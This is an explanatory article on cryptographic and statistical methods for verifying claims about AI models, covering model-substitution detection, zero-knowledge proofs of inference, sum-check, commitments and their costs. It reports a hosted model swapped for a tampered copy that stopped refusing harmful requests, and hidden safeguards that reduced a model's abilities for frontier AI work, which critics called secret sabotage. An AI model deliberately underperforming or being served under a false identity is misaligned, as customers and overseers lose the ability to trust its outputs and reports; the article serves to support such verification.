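# Cryptographic proofs of AI training and inference, and whether the public can rely on them

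## What is claimed about an AI model, and what it means to check a claim by machine

Cryptographic proofs of AI training and inference are methods for checking, by computer, what a company says about an AI model. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to get an answer. Both usually happen on machines that outsiders cannot inspect, so a person who wants to know which model wrote a reply, or what data went into that model, mostly has to trust the company. These methods replace some of that trust with evidence, such as mathematical proofs about a computation, logs of a training run that an auditor can partly replay, and reports signed with a key inside a chip. The mathematics dates from the 1980s, but its use on neural networks is much more recent. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searched the literature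 from June 2017 onward and selected 27 representative studies.

### What an outsider can see

Most people use large models through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), customers receive text and may also get a little metadata, such as the probabilities the model gave to its words, but they have no access to the model's internal numbers or the machines. Outside auditors typically see the same interface as customers, after the fact, and have no control over the prompts or the internal logs, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). A provider that bills for a large model but answers some requests with a small one saves money, and no single reply reveals the substitution.

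Statistics over many replies can sometimes reveal that a service is substituting another model for the one it names. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes such a test and a trial of it on real services, with 143,955 responses in all. On 26 honest services offering one of two named models, the false alarm rate was at or below 6.9 per cent. When a substitute answered one request in ten, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. The test is useful to a customer with the time and money to collect many replies, but it cannot show whether a particular reply came from the right model.

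A model can also be swapped when the provider is honest. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes how an intruder replaced a model that the company hosts with a copy that had been edited to stop refusing harmful requests. The copy answered customers for about 53 hours. It did as well as the original on capability tests, but it refused only 1 of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, where the original refused 98. On HarmBench, a similar set of 240 requests, it refused none, where the original refused 198. If a customer had asked during that time which model was running, the company would probably have given the wrong answer in good faith.

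Some changes are deliberate policy. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, that the service might switch models message by message during a sensitive conversation, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The user would then have only ChatGPT's own answer as evidence of which model was active. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that users could not see. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reported that the safeguards reduced the model's abilities for people working on frontier AI development, and that the company apologised after critics spoke of secret sabotage. Two months earlier, users who felt that Claude had got worse were trading anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts on public forums to work out what had changed, according to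 Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

A citizen who wants to know how a company trained its model has less evidence than any of these customers, who can at least study the replies they receive. The public can examine only the finished model and whatever the developer chooses to write about it.

### A model as arithmetic

Machines can check claims about training and inference because both are long sequences of arithmetic. A model is a list of numbers called weights, often billions of them. To run it, a program turns the input text into numbers, multiplies them by tables of weights (matrices), passes the results through some simple functions, and repeats this for each layer. The result is a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts over. As a rule of thumb, each token takes one multiplication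 and one addition per weight, so a model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 billion operations for each token of its reply. In symbols, y = f(θ, x), where f is the program, θ the weights, x the input and y the output.

Training uses the same arithmetic and adds a correction. The program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs were from the desired ones. Calculus then shows in which direction each weight should move to lower the loss, and every weight moves a little:

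new θ = old θ − η × g

Here g is the gradient, the list of those directions, and η is the size of the step. A training run repeats this step many times. If the starting weights, the data and its order, the random choices and the rounding are all fixed, the result is fixed too.

A claim about training or inference can be stated as "this arithmetic on these numbers gives this result", which a machine can check. "The model is safe" cannot be checked this way until someone specifies which computation would count as showing it.

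### Four kinds of claim

What companies say about their models falls into four kinds, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

1. Which model produced an output. A host tells a customer that a given reply came from a given model, unmodified.
2. Which procedure and data produced the model. A developer says that it trained only on licensed text, or left certain material out.
3. What score or property the model has. It got so many questions right on an exam, or it refuses so many harmful requests out of a hundred.
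4. Which software surrounds it. This covers the hidden instructions that an operator places before the user's text, the filters, the router that picks a model for each message, and the code that stores prompts or deletes them.

Peng and colleagues sort the research on zero-knowledge proofs into verifiable inference, training and testing, which match the first three items. The surrounding software has mostly been checked with a different technique, attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the code loaded on a machine.

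The Prime Intellect incident shows that some of the four claims can be true while others are false. The claim about which model was answering was false. A claim about the model's exam scores would still have been true, but a claim about its refusals would have been badly wrong. According to the notice, the intruder did not change the conversation template or the serving configuration, so a claim about those parts of the software around the model would also have been true.

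### The vocabulary of proof

The party that makes a claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. In practice both are programs, the prover running on the company's servers and the verifier perhaps on a laptop. The exact formal claim being checked is the statement. For a reply from a hosted model, the statement might be that there are weights θ that match a published fingerprint, and that the program f, run with θ on the input x, gives the output y. A proof establishes only what the statement says, and this one does not mention the model's brand name or whether y is good advice.

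The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one weight among billions produces an entirely different string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights as a commitment, which keeps the weights secret but prevents the developer from replacing them unnoticed. If the data are easy to guess, the developer mixes in a secret random number first, since otherwise outsiders could hash their guesses and compare. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of public weights and check that they belong to the named model. When the weights are secret, a commitment can help show that today's model is the one an evaluator tested in March, but it does not establish what that model is.

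The textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) starts with two requirements for any proof system. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true statement from a prover who follows the rules. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false statement, except with some tiny probability, whatever the prover does. Many practical systems meet a slightly weaker version of soundness, in which convincing "proofs" of false statements exist but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. Specialists call these systems arguments, although nearly everyone else calls them proofs.

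A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. In Thaler's example, Alice has published the hash of a secret password and later wants to show Bob that she is the same person. If she sent him the password, he could impersonate her from then on. With a zero-knowledge proof, she can convince him that she knows a password with that hash without giving him anything he can reuse. Similarly, a developer with valuable weights may want to prove a claim about them without revealing them.

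The last term, succinctness, means that the proof is short. In the systems discussed here, checking it also takes far less work than redoing the computation. A zkSNARK has all of these properties and consists of a single message from prover to verifier.

### Checking a product without redoing it

It may seem odd that anyone could check a computation for less than the price of doing it. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how, and it concerns the very operation that fills most of a neural network's running time, the multiplication of matrices. Take two small ones, with each inner bracket a row:

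A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The prover claims that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, say (2, 5), and works out two things.

- B times r is (5·2 + 6·5, 7·2 + 8·5) = (40, 54). A times that is (40 + 2·54, 3·40 + 4·54) = (148, 336).
- C times r is (19·2 + 22·5, 43·2 + 50·5) = (148, 336).

The results agree, as they must when C is correct, because A(Br) = (AB)r. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last entry of Cr would have been 43·2 + 51·5 = 341, and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

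For large matrices, the check takes less computation than redoing the multiplication because the verifier never multiplies two matrices together. The schoolbook product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, each of which takes n multiplications, for n³ in all. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only n², and the verifier does that three times. In the toy example, the check takes more multiplications than the full product, 12 compared with 8. For n = 10,000, it takes 300 million compared with a trillion. There are faster ways to multiply matrices than the schoolbook method, but for large n the check takes less computation than any of them.

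The check doesn't work if the prover can guess r. A prover who knows that r will be (2, 5) can add 5 to one entry of a row and subtract 2 from the next, since 5·2 − 2·5 = 0. The false product [[19, 22], [48, 48]] then passes, because its bottom row gives 48·2 + 48·5 = 336, the same as the true one. With r = (3, 5), the true bottom row would give 379 and the false one 384. The verifier therefore has to choose r at random, and only after the prover has fixed C.

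Thaler bounds the chance that a wrong C passes the check. In his version, all arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime p, and the column is (1, s, s², …) for one random number s. Multiplying a row of C by that column evaluates a polynomial at s, with the row's entries as coefficients. Two different polynomials of degree n − 1 or less agree at no more than n − 1 points, so a wrong row passes for at most n − 1 of the p possible choices of s. With n = 10,000 and p near 2⁶¹, the chance is less than one in 200 trillion.

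Freivalds' check keeps nothing secret from the verifier, since the verifier holds all three matrices, and it is not succinct, since the verifier has to read them. It also checks only one multiplication. Modern proof systems still use a random test that a wrong answer will almost certainly fail, but they combine it with cryptography. One of their main tools, the sum-check protocol, uses randomness in a similar way to let the verifier check very long sums.

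### Who gets to check

An interactive proof of this kind may convince only the person who asked the questions, because it relies on the prover not being able to predict them. Thaler gives the example of Peggy, who convinces Victor by answering his random questions. If Victor then shows the transcript to Tammy, she has no reason to be convinced unless she trusts Victor, since Peggy might have known the questions in advance.

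A publicly checkable proof is one that anyone can test from published material, without a secret key or the prover's permission. Cryptographers usually achieve this by deriving the verifier's questions from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, so that nobody has to question the prover live. Other checks stay private because the checker has to see the weights or the training data, which the developer will show only to an auditor it chooses. Everyone else then relies on the auditor's competence and independence. That may be good enough for many purposes, but sceptics cannot run the test themselves, as they could with a publicly checkable proof.

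Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea of proof by questioning in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989; first version 1985). One of their examples concerns remainders after division by some number x. The prover claims that y is not the remainder of any square. The verifier secretly tosses a coin, picks a random z, and sends either z² or z² times y. If the claim is true, only the first is a square, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which it received. If the claim is false, both are random squares and the prover can only guess. A cheating prover has about one chance in a million of guessing correctly for twenty rounds. Goldwasser and her co-authors stressed that the verifier need not trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin tosses. They also defined a proof as zero knowledge if the verifier, knowing only that the statement is true,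 could have generated by itself everything it sees in the exchange, or something practically indistinguishable.

### From proofs to claims about AI

Calls for AI developers to make checkable claims have a separate, more political history. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that developers had adopted many ethics principles, but outsiders had few good ways to check whether developers followed them. The paper called for "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and can be assessed using evidence. It drew a comparison with flying, where passengers' trust depends on the technology, laws and institutions behind the aircraft and little on the manufacturer's publicity.

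Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, ranging from outside audits and rewards for finding flaws to secure hardware and computing power for academics. The recommendations do not include cryptographic proof that a company trained or ran a model as stated. Brundage and colleagues used "verify" loosely, to mean gathering evidence that makes a claim more or less likely, and they warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

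Cryptographic methods aim to give firmer assurance about a narrower claim. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, summarize the user's worry as "I don't trust that Output = Program(Input)". They distinguish this from the worries that the program does not do what people wanted and that it received the wrong input. No method removes the need for trust altogether, even for this narrower claim. According to Peng and colleagues, the security of zero-knowledge proofs depends on cryptographic assumptions, and that of protected hardware depends on the vendor and the platform. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that chips from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA now let a provider produce certificates of the code that is running, which a client can check before sending a prompt. The table shows what a member of the public must trust in each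 case.

| Method | How the check works | Whom or what one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | None | The company |
| Statistical test of replies | Compare many replies with the known behaviour of the claimed model | The tester, and the provider not to treat test requests specially |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Run a short checking program | Cryptographic assumptions, and the people who designed and coded the proof system |
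| Training log with spot checks | Repeat selected training steps | The auditor who sees the data, and the unpredictability of the selection |
| Partial re-execution of inference | Repeat some of the model's computation | Whoever holds a copy of the weights and does the repeating |
| Attestation | Compare a chip's signed report with published fingerprints of the software | The chip maker, and the physical security of the machine |

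## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference is built

Freivalds' check verifies one matrix product, and the verifier must hold all three matrices. A large language model computes hundreds of these products for every reply, along with exponentials and square roots, and its owner usually wants to keep the weights secret. A proof of inference has to extend the random test to the whole computation.

Peng and colleagues describe a proof system as three programs. KeyGen reads a formal description of the computation and produces a proving key and a verification key, both public. Prove takes the proving key, the prompt, the reply and the secret weights, and produces the proof. Verify takes the verification key, the prompt, the reply and the proof, and accepts or rejects. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system of this kind in which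 the provider commits to a model once and then proves that each reply came from it.

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The input to a layer is a table X with one row of numbers for each token of the text so far. A typical layer does the following.

1. It rescales each row to a standard size (normalisation).
2. It multiplies the table by three weight matrices, which gives three new tables, Q, K and V.
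3. It multiplies Q by K turned on its side, which gives a score for every pair of tokens. It turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one (softmax) and multiplies these by V. This is the attention step.
4. It multiplies the result by another weight matrix and adds X back in.
5. It normalises again, multiplies by a large matrix, passes every entry through a fixed curve called an activation function, multiplies by a second large matrix, and adds back the table from step 4.

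The output has the same shape as X and becomes the input to the next layer.

### Committing to the weights

The commitment step produces a short public value from the weights. Systems first turn the weights into a polynomial, because the verifier will later need its value at a random point, which depends on all the weights, and evidence that this value is correct. An ordinary hash of the file would fix the weights but would not by itself provide that evidence.

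Take a table of four weights, 0, 1, 3 and 6, and label their positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Exactly one polynomial without squares takes those values at those positions:

g(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y

The polynomial holds the same information as the table, but it also has values at points outside the table, such as (5,7). Changing one weight changes the polynomial at almost every point, so a verifier can detect the change by checking it at one random point. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 2²⁴ entries and becomes a polynomial in 24 variables.

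A polynomial commitment is a short value that fixes such a polynomial. The prover can later open the commitment at any point, which means stating the polynomial's value there and proving that the committed polynomial has that value.

### Turning real numbers into integers

Proof systems of this kind do exact arithmetic in a finite field, such as the remainders modulo a prime p in Thaler's version of Freivalds' check. Models use real numbers, which can be fractional or negative, so this step converts them to scaled integers.

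With a scale of 16, the weight 0.75 becomes 12 and the input −1.5 becomes −24. Their product is −288 at a scale of 16 × 16 = 256, which represents the correct value, −288/256 = −1.125. To keep the scale from growing with every multiplication, the prover divides the product by 16, rounds, and proves that the dropped remainder was between 0 and 15. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, converted DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, into a provable form by scaling its numbers by powers of two in this way.

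A negative number −k becomes p − k. The prime p must be larger than the range of values the computation can produce, because otherwise different numbers can have the same remainder. Modulo 97, for example, −288 and 3 both become 3.

### Proving matrix products by sum-check

The next step reduces the claim that Y = XW to two smaller claims, one about X and one about W, each at a single random point.

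Every entry of Y is a sum of products of entries of X and W. The same is true of the polynomials that encode the three tables. If X̃, W̃ and Ỹ are those polynomials, then at any points u and v

Ỹ(u, v) = Σ X̃(u, b) · W̃(b, v)

where the sum runs over all strings b of zeros and ones of a certain length. The verifier picks u and v at random and the prover states the value of Ỹ(u, v). What remains is to check one long sum.

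Systems do this with the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It checks the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of 0 and 1, removing one variable per round. Suppose the prover claims that the four values of g from above add up to 10 modulo 97.

- The prover sends 8X + 1, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 9, add up to 10.
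- The verifier picks a random challenge, 5. Since 8·5 + 1 = 41, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41.
- The prover sends 11Y + 15, which should equal g(5, Y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 26, which add up to 41.
- The verifier picks another challenge, 7, and computes 11·7 + 15 = 92. It then works out g(5, 7) = 70 + 15 + 7 = 92 and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims 11. It cannot send 8X + 1, whose values add up to 10, so it sends another line, such as 9X + 1, whose values 1 and 10 add up to 11. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. The prover can therefore return to a true claim in this round only if the verifier picks 0, which has a one in 97 chance. With the challenge 5, the false line gives 46 instead of 41, so the prover must defend another false claim. It can try 16Y + 15, since 15 + 31 = 46, but that agrees with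 the true line, 11Y + 15, only at Y = 0. With the challenge 7, the new false line gives 127, which is 30 modulo 97. The verifier computes g(5, 7), gets 92 and rejects the proof.

Over the two rounds, the cheat succeeds with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 per cent. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) restates the general bound, vd/|S|, where v is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any one variable, and |S| is the number of possible challenges. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) contains a formally verified bound of the same kind.

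A 2 per cent chance that cheating succeeds would be far too high for a service that answers millions of requests. Real systems draw their challenges from fields with about 2¹²⁸ elements. For a matrix product with 4,096 terms in each sum, there are 12 variables and d is 2, so the chance is 24 in 2¹²⁸, or less than one in 10³⁷.

Sum-check also adds little to the prover's work on a matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ operations, and the proof takes only about n² more. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving training, has to handle the same layer operations and uses the same sum-check component for every weight matrix and for both products inside attention. Even so, the prover's work in sum-check has become a bottleneck in modern proof systems, according to *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues,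 2026).

Wang proves a matrix product in another way, closer to Freivalds' algorithm, by multiplying the entries by powers of one random number z and checking a single equation between the results. For an a-by-n matrix times an n-by-b matrix, this reduces the number of constraints from about anb to about an + nb, and the prover can reuse the part that concerns the weights from one request to the next.

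In the toy example, the verifier could compute g(5, 7) because it knew g. A customer does not know W and so cannot compute the final value of W̃, which is left as a claim to check at the end.

### Softmax, normalisation and activations

Sum-check needs polynomials of low degree, so it can't handle exponentials or square roots directly. These functions can be built from additions and multiplications in the field, but according to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), proving them this way often takes more work than proving anything else in the model. Provers usually rely instead on a public table of the function's inputs and outputs. The prover shows that each secret input, paired with its claimed output, is a row of the table, without revealing which row.

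For ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, part of the table would be (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2). A random number chosen by the verifier folds each pair into a single value. *VeriLoRA* (2025) gives the test for membership. The prover commits to a count mⱼ of how often it used each table value tⱼ. Then the verifier picks a random β and checks that

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

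where the sᵢ are the secret values. If the table is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the secret values are 1, 3, 3, the counts are 0, 1, 0, 2, and both sides equal 1/(β + 1) + 2/(β + 3). If the prover slips in a 5, the left side gains a term 1/(β + 5) that no choice of counts can reproduce, and the two sides differ for almost every β. Both sides are long sums, so sum-check can take over from there.

A table for every 16-bit input has 65,536 rows, which is manageable, and *NanoZK* (2026) uses 16-bit tables for softmax, normalisation and two common activation functions. A table for 32-bit inputs would have over four billion rows. For the exponentials in softmax, *zkLLMPoT* avoids large tables by shifting each row of scores so that none is positive, then splitting the exponent into digits. For example, e^−3.47 can be found by multiplying e^−3, e^−0.4 and e^−0.07, so three tables of ten rows replace one table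 of a thousand. Multiplying the table entries raises the degree of *zkLLMPoT*'s sum-checks to 4.

For normalisation, the layer divides each row by the square root of the average of its squares. Wang has the prover supply the root and prove only that it is right, which is much easier than computing a root inside the proof. For example, the squares of the row (3, −5, 4, 8) add up to 114, which is 4·28 + 2, so the average is 28 with a remainder of 2. Wang's formula adds 1 for stability, giving 29. The prover supplies 5 as the root, and the proof confirms that 5² ≤ 29 < 6² and that the remainder is less than 4. In a real model the scaled integers are much larger, so rounding the root matters less.

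For ReLU, *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) recommends splitting the input into bits instead of using a lookup table. Each bit b has to satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and the sign bit then determines whether the output is the input itself or zero.

### Joining the layers

At the end of a sum-check for Y = XW, the verifier has a claim about X at a random point. X was the output of the previous operation, so the verifier starts from this claim to check that operation, and works backwards in this way from the reply to the prompt. When a table feeds two operations, as X does when the layer adds it back in, the verifier uses a random coefficient to merge the two claims about it into one. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published this method, known as GKR, in 2008. Peng and colleagues note that it suits neural networks because they already come in layers.

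When the chain reaches the prompt, the verifier can check the chain's last claim itself, because it knows the prompt. It has yet to check its list of claims about the weights, along with similar claims about any intermediate values that the prover committed to for the lookups.

*NanoZK* proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments, so that the committed output of one layer is the committed input of the next. The total proof size grows with the number of layers, reaching about 83 kilobytes for twelve. Wang uses recursion, in which the prover proves that it has correctly verified two earlier proofs. Repeating this merges the proofs in pairs until one proof of constant size is left.

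The model runs again for every token of its reply, so a proof that encoded each run could be very long. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies the finished sequence. A transformer can process a complete text in one pass and produce scores for the next token at every position, so the proof can confirm that each token in the reply follows from the scores at the position before it. DeepProve covers every operation in GPT-2 and Gemma 3, small models from OpenAI and Google. The two models differ in their attention, normalisation and encoding of word order, and each difference needed its own treatment. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this work with a library of proofs for single operations that developers can combine for different models.

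### Opening the commitments

The prover must now prove the claims about the weights. In the toy example, the only claim is that the committed polynomial equals 92 at (5, 7). If there are many claims, the verifier can combine them with random coefficients so that the prover has to open far fewer points. At the end of this step, the verifier accepts or rejects the proof.

Some commitment schemes use elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them together. A computer can quickly add a point to itself n times, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover a large n from the result. In KZG, a widely used scheme of this type, the commitment and the proof for an opening are each a single point on the curve.

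Another family needs only a hash function. The prover stretches the table into a longer list with an error-correcting code, so two different tables produce lists that differ in many places. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash is left, which it publishes. To check an opening, the verifier asks for entries at random positions, each with the hashes that connect it to the published hash. These entries and hashes make the proof longer.

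Sum-check alone does not keep the weights secret. In the toy example, the messages 8X + 1 and 11Y + 15 give the verifier three independent equations about four secret numbers. Zero-knowledge systems hide the messages, for instance by adding a random polynomial to g and proving the sum of the combined polynomial.

### Removing the live verifier

To make the proof publicly checkable, the prover derives the challenges by hashing. This method, known as the Fiat–Shamir transform, turns the exchange between prover and verifier into a single file. Each hash covers everything that came before the challenge, including the commitment, the prompt and the reply. In the example, the prover would get its first challenge by hashing these together with the claim 10 and the message 8X + 1, then reducing the result modulo 97.

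The transform gives a cheating prover more opportunities, because it can try different messages in private until the hash produces a challenge it can pass. A prover who claims 11 can choose among many false first lines, and each has about one chance in 97 of producing the challenge at which it meets the true line. A computer can quickly make a hundred or so attempts, and one will probably work. For this reason, Bitan and colleagues distinguish between the two settings. With a live verifier, designers typically accept about a one-in-a-trillion chance that a false proof passes. Without one, security depends on how many hashes an attacker would have to compute, and a common target is 2¹²⁸. The underlying theorem assumes that the hash function's outputs are truly random, which no real hash function achieves.

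### Setup, proof size and quantum computers

KZG needs a trusted setup, in which somebody picks a secret number, uses it to compute public parameters, and then destroys it. Anyone who kept the number could forge proofs of false statements, and no verifier could tell. Organisers reduce this risk by having many people contribute to the secret, which stays safe as long as at least one of them destroys their part. According to Wang, Groth16, an older system, needs a new setup for every circuit (the formal description of one computation), while one PLONK setup serves many circuits. Wang's system builds on Kimchi, a descendant of PLONK, and requires no trusted setup.

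Someone with a large quantum computer could recover the secrets that elliptic curves protect, then forge proofs in proof systems that rely on them. No known quantum method breaks good hash functions in the same way. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, FlashProve relies on the hash function BLAKE2 and uses no elliptic curves. It runs about 2,000 sum-checks for each request, and each proof is about 19 megabytes.

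| Construction | Trusted setup | Proof size | Could a large quantum computer forge proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Yes, for every circuit | Constant, a few hundred bytes at most | Yes |
| PLONK with KZG | Yes, reusable | Constant, roughly a kilobyte | Yes |
| Kimchi with recursion (Wang) | No | Constant | Yes |
| Hash-based (FlashProve) | No | About 19 megabytes per response | Not by any known method |

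A 19-megabyte proof is a modest download for someone checking a single reply, but storing one for every reply would be a burden for a provider. The quantum threat matters mostly for later checks. A proof that people verified in 2026 was good evidence then, but anyone who finds an elliptic-curve proof after quantum computers can break that cryptography will need other evidence that the proof is old.

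Developers also have to choose between general and specialised provers. a16z crypto's *Jolt Alpha* documents a virtual machine that proves ordinary functions written in the programming language Rust. The developer marks a function as provable, the compiler turns it into instructions for a simple processor, and the system proves that the processor executed them correctly. This works for almost any program but is inefficient for neural networks, because every multiplication in a matrix product becomes at least one instruction to prove. The work therefore grows with n³, while sum-check's additional work grows with n². *Jolt Atlas* instead uses sum-check on whole tables of numbers, and lookups for the other functions. With a specialised prover, however, a new kind of layer may need a new protocol, and each one is another place for mistakes.

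### The integer model and the model that answers

Everything so far proves a statement about the scaled integers, but providers mostly run their models in floating-point arithmetic. This keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the results depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Bitan and colleagues point out that programmers usually cannot control this order on graphics processors, so the same program can give different results when run twice on the same machine. An exact proof of such a run would have to specify every rounding.

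The proof applies to the text that the user receives if the integer model writes the reply. But if a floating-point model writes it and the integer model is used only for the proof, the two may disagree. Suppose the top two tokens have scores of 7.31 and 7.30. Multiplied by 16 and rounded, both become 117, so the integer model has a tie and may pick a different token from the original model, which can change the rest of the reply.

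Measurements suggest that careful rounding does little harm on average. *NanoZK* reports that its tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001, and Gailly and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy. These averages show that the integer model is about as good as the original, but not that it would have given the same answer to a particular prompt.

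Rounding weights, or quantisation, is also common outside cryptography because it saves memory. FlashProve's test model, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with about 400 billion weights, took up 232 gigabytes according to 杨, or less than five bits per weight. A customer may therefore be getting a quantised model anyway. The provider needs to commit to the same quantised model it advertises. Outsiders can check that by repeating the rounding, but only if the weights are public.

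### Proving approximate arithmetic directly

Bitan, DeStefano, Goldwasser, Ishai, Kalai and Thaler (Eurocrypt 2026) want to avoid the conversion to integers. They object that current systems prove the exact execution of a computation that only approximates the intended one. Their version of sum-check works with real or complex numbers, and the two sides of each of the verifier's checks only have to agree to within a tolerance δ.

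Over the real numbers, two different lines can come close at the challenge without meeting, which isn't possible in the finite field. For example, the false line 9X + 1 differs from the true line 8X + 1 by X, so if the challenge is 0.1, an error that started at 1 shrinks to 0.1. A cheat who is a little lucky in every round might reduce the error until it is below the tolerance.

Bitan and colleagues prove that this rarely works if the initial error is large enough. When the prover's claim is wrong by more than Δ, the verifier accepts it with a probability of at most about

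vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where c is about 3d for real numbers and about 2d for complex ones. The first term is the old bound, and the second becomes small when Δ is much larger than δ. An honest prover always passes, provided that δ is large enough compared with the rounding errors. The result holds for any way of doing the arithmetic that keeps each operation's error within a known limit.

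For the product of two lists of about a billion numbers each (multiplied entry by entry, then summed), Δ has to be 2¹¹¹ times δ to limit a false claim's chance of passing to one half. To get that chance below one in a billion, the factor has to be about 2²²⁷. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 significant bits, so both parties have to combine several machine words for each number. The paper also leaves open how to build a polynomial commitment that stays sound under approximation, which a complete zkSNARK would need.

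It also left open the step from one sum to a whole circuit, which Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, took in November 2026. They adapt GKR to layered circuits in which every gate adds or multiplies two complex numbers from the layer before. Let C(x) be the exact result that the circuit would give without any rounding, and y the result that the prover claims. For any accuracy Δ and error probability ε that the user chooses, there is a smaller threshold Δ₀ with two guarantees:

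- If y is within Δ₀ of C(x), the verifier always accepts an honest prover.
- If y is further than Δ from C(x), the verifier accepts with a probability of at most ε, however much computing power the prover has.

The theorem gives no guarantee between the two thresholds. To get the guarantees outside that range, Das and colleagues keep every random challenge on the unit circle (the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero), where their bounds on shrinking errors hold. Ordinary GKR merges two claims about a layer in a way that takes the challenges off the circle. In the new protocol, the prover first states the two values, a and b. The verifier then draws a random number λ from the circle and continues with a + λb. Because the prover must fix both values before it knows λ, it cannot arrange for their errors to cancel. Das and colleagues set the tolerances by working backwards from the last check,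 which is on the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable through every layer.

The number of bits of precision that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit, so a model with many layers could require a lot of computation. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so softmax and activation functions would first have to be approximated using those operations. Das and colleagues have a zero-knowledge version and a version with a single question and answer. Theלatter depends on the verifier's private random choices, so the public cannot check it.

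Even a complete system of this kind would leave a provider some room to influence the output. Bitan and colleagues warn that a prover who can control the direction of rounding errors may be able to steer a result within the tolerance. If a provider proves that each score is accurate to within Δ, the next token is certain only when the best score exceeds the second best by more than 2Δ. Otherwise, the provider may be able to choose between the top two tokens.

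## What proofs of inference cost and cover today

In 2017, researchers could prove the output of a three- or four-layer network that recognised handwritten digits. In November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve proved the output of a language model with 400 billion weights. But proving a reply still takes far more computing than generating it, and FlashProve handles only short texts.

### From digit recognisers to language models

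*SafetyNets* (2017), by Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, applied sum-check to small networks that recognised digits and speech sounds. To avoid the problem of activation functions, these networks squared each number instead, since a square is already a polynomial. *zkCNN* (2021), by Liu, Xie and Zhang, took 88 seconds to prove an inference by an image classifier with 15 million weights. The proof was 341 kilobytes and took less than a tenth of a second to check. *zkLLM* (2024), by Sun, Li and Zhang, reported proving an inference by a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

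*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a GPT-2 inference in less than 25 seconds and measured speed-ups of nearly 185 and 279 times over two earlier systems. Gailly and colleagues argue that zkGPT was still a partial prototype that handled a single token, and that zkLLM concentrated on particular components such as softmax. The zkLLM paper, however, describes its proof as covering the entire inference.

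DeepProve, built by Gailly and colleagues, covers every token of the reply. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, so a 300-token reply from Gemma 3 would take about three and a half minutes to prove. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work across several machines raises the proving speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Six of the ten authors work for Lagrange Labs, a company that develops proof systems, so the reported speeds and the criticism of rival systems come partly from a vendor.

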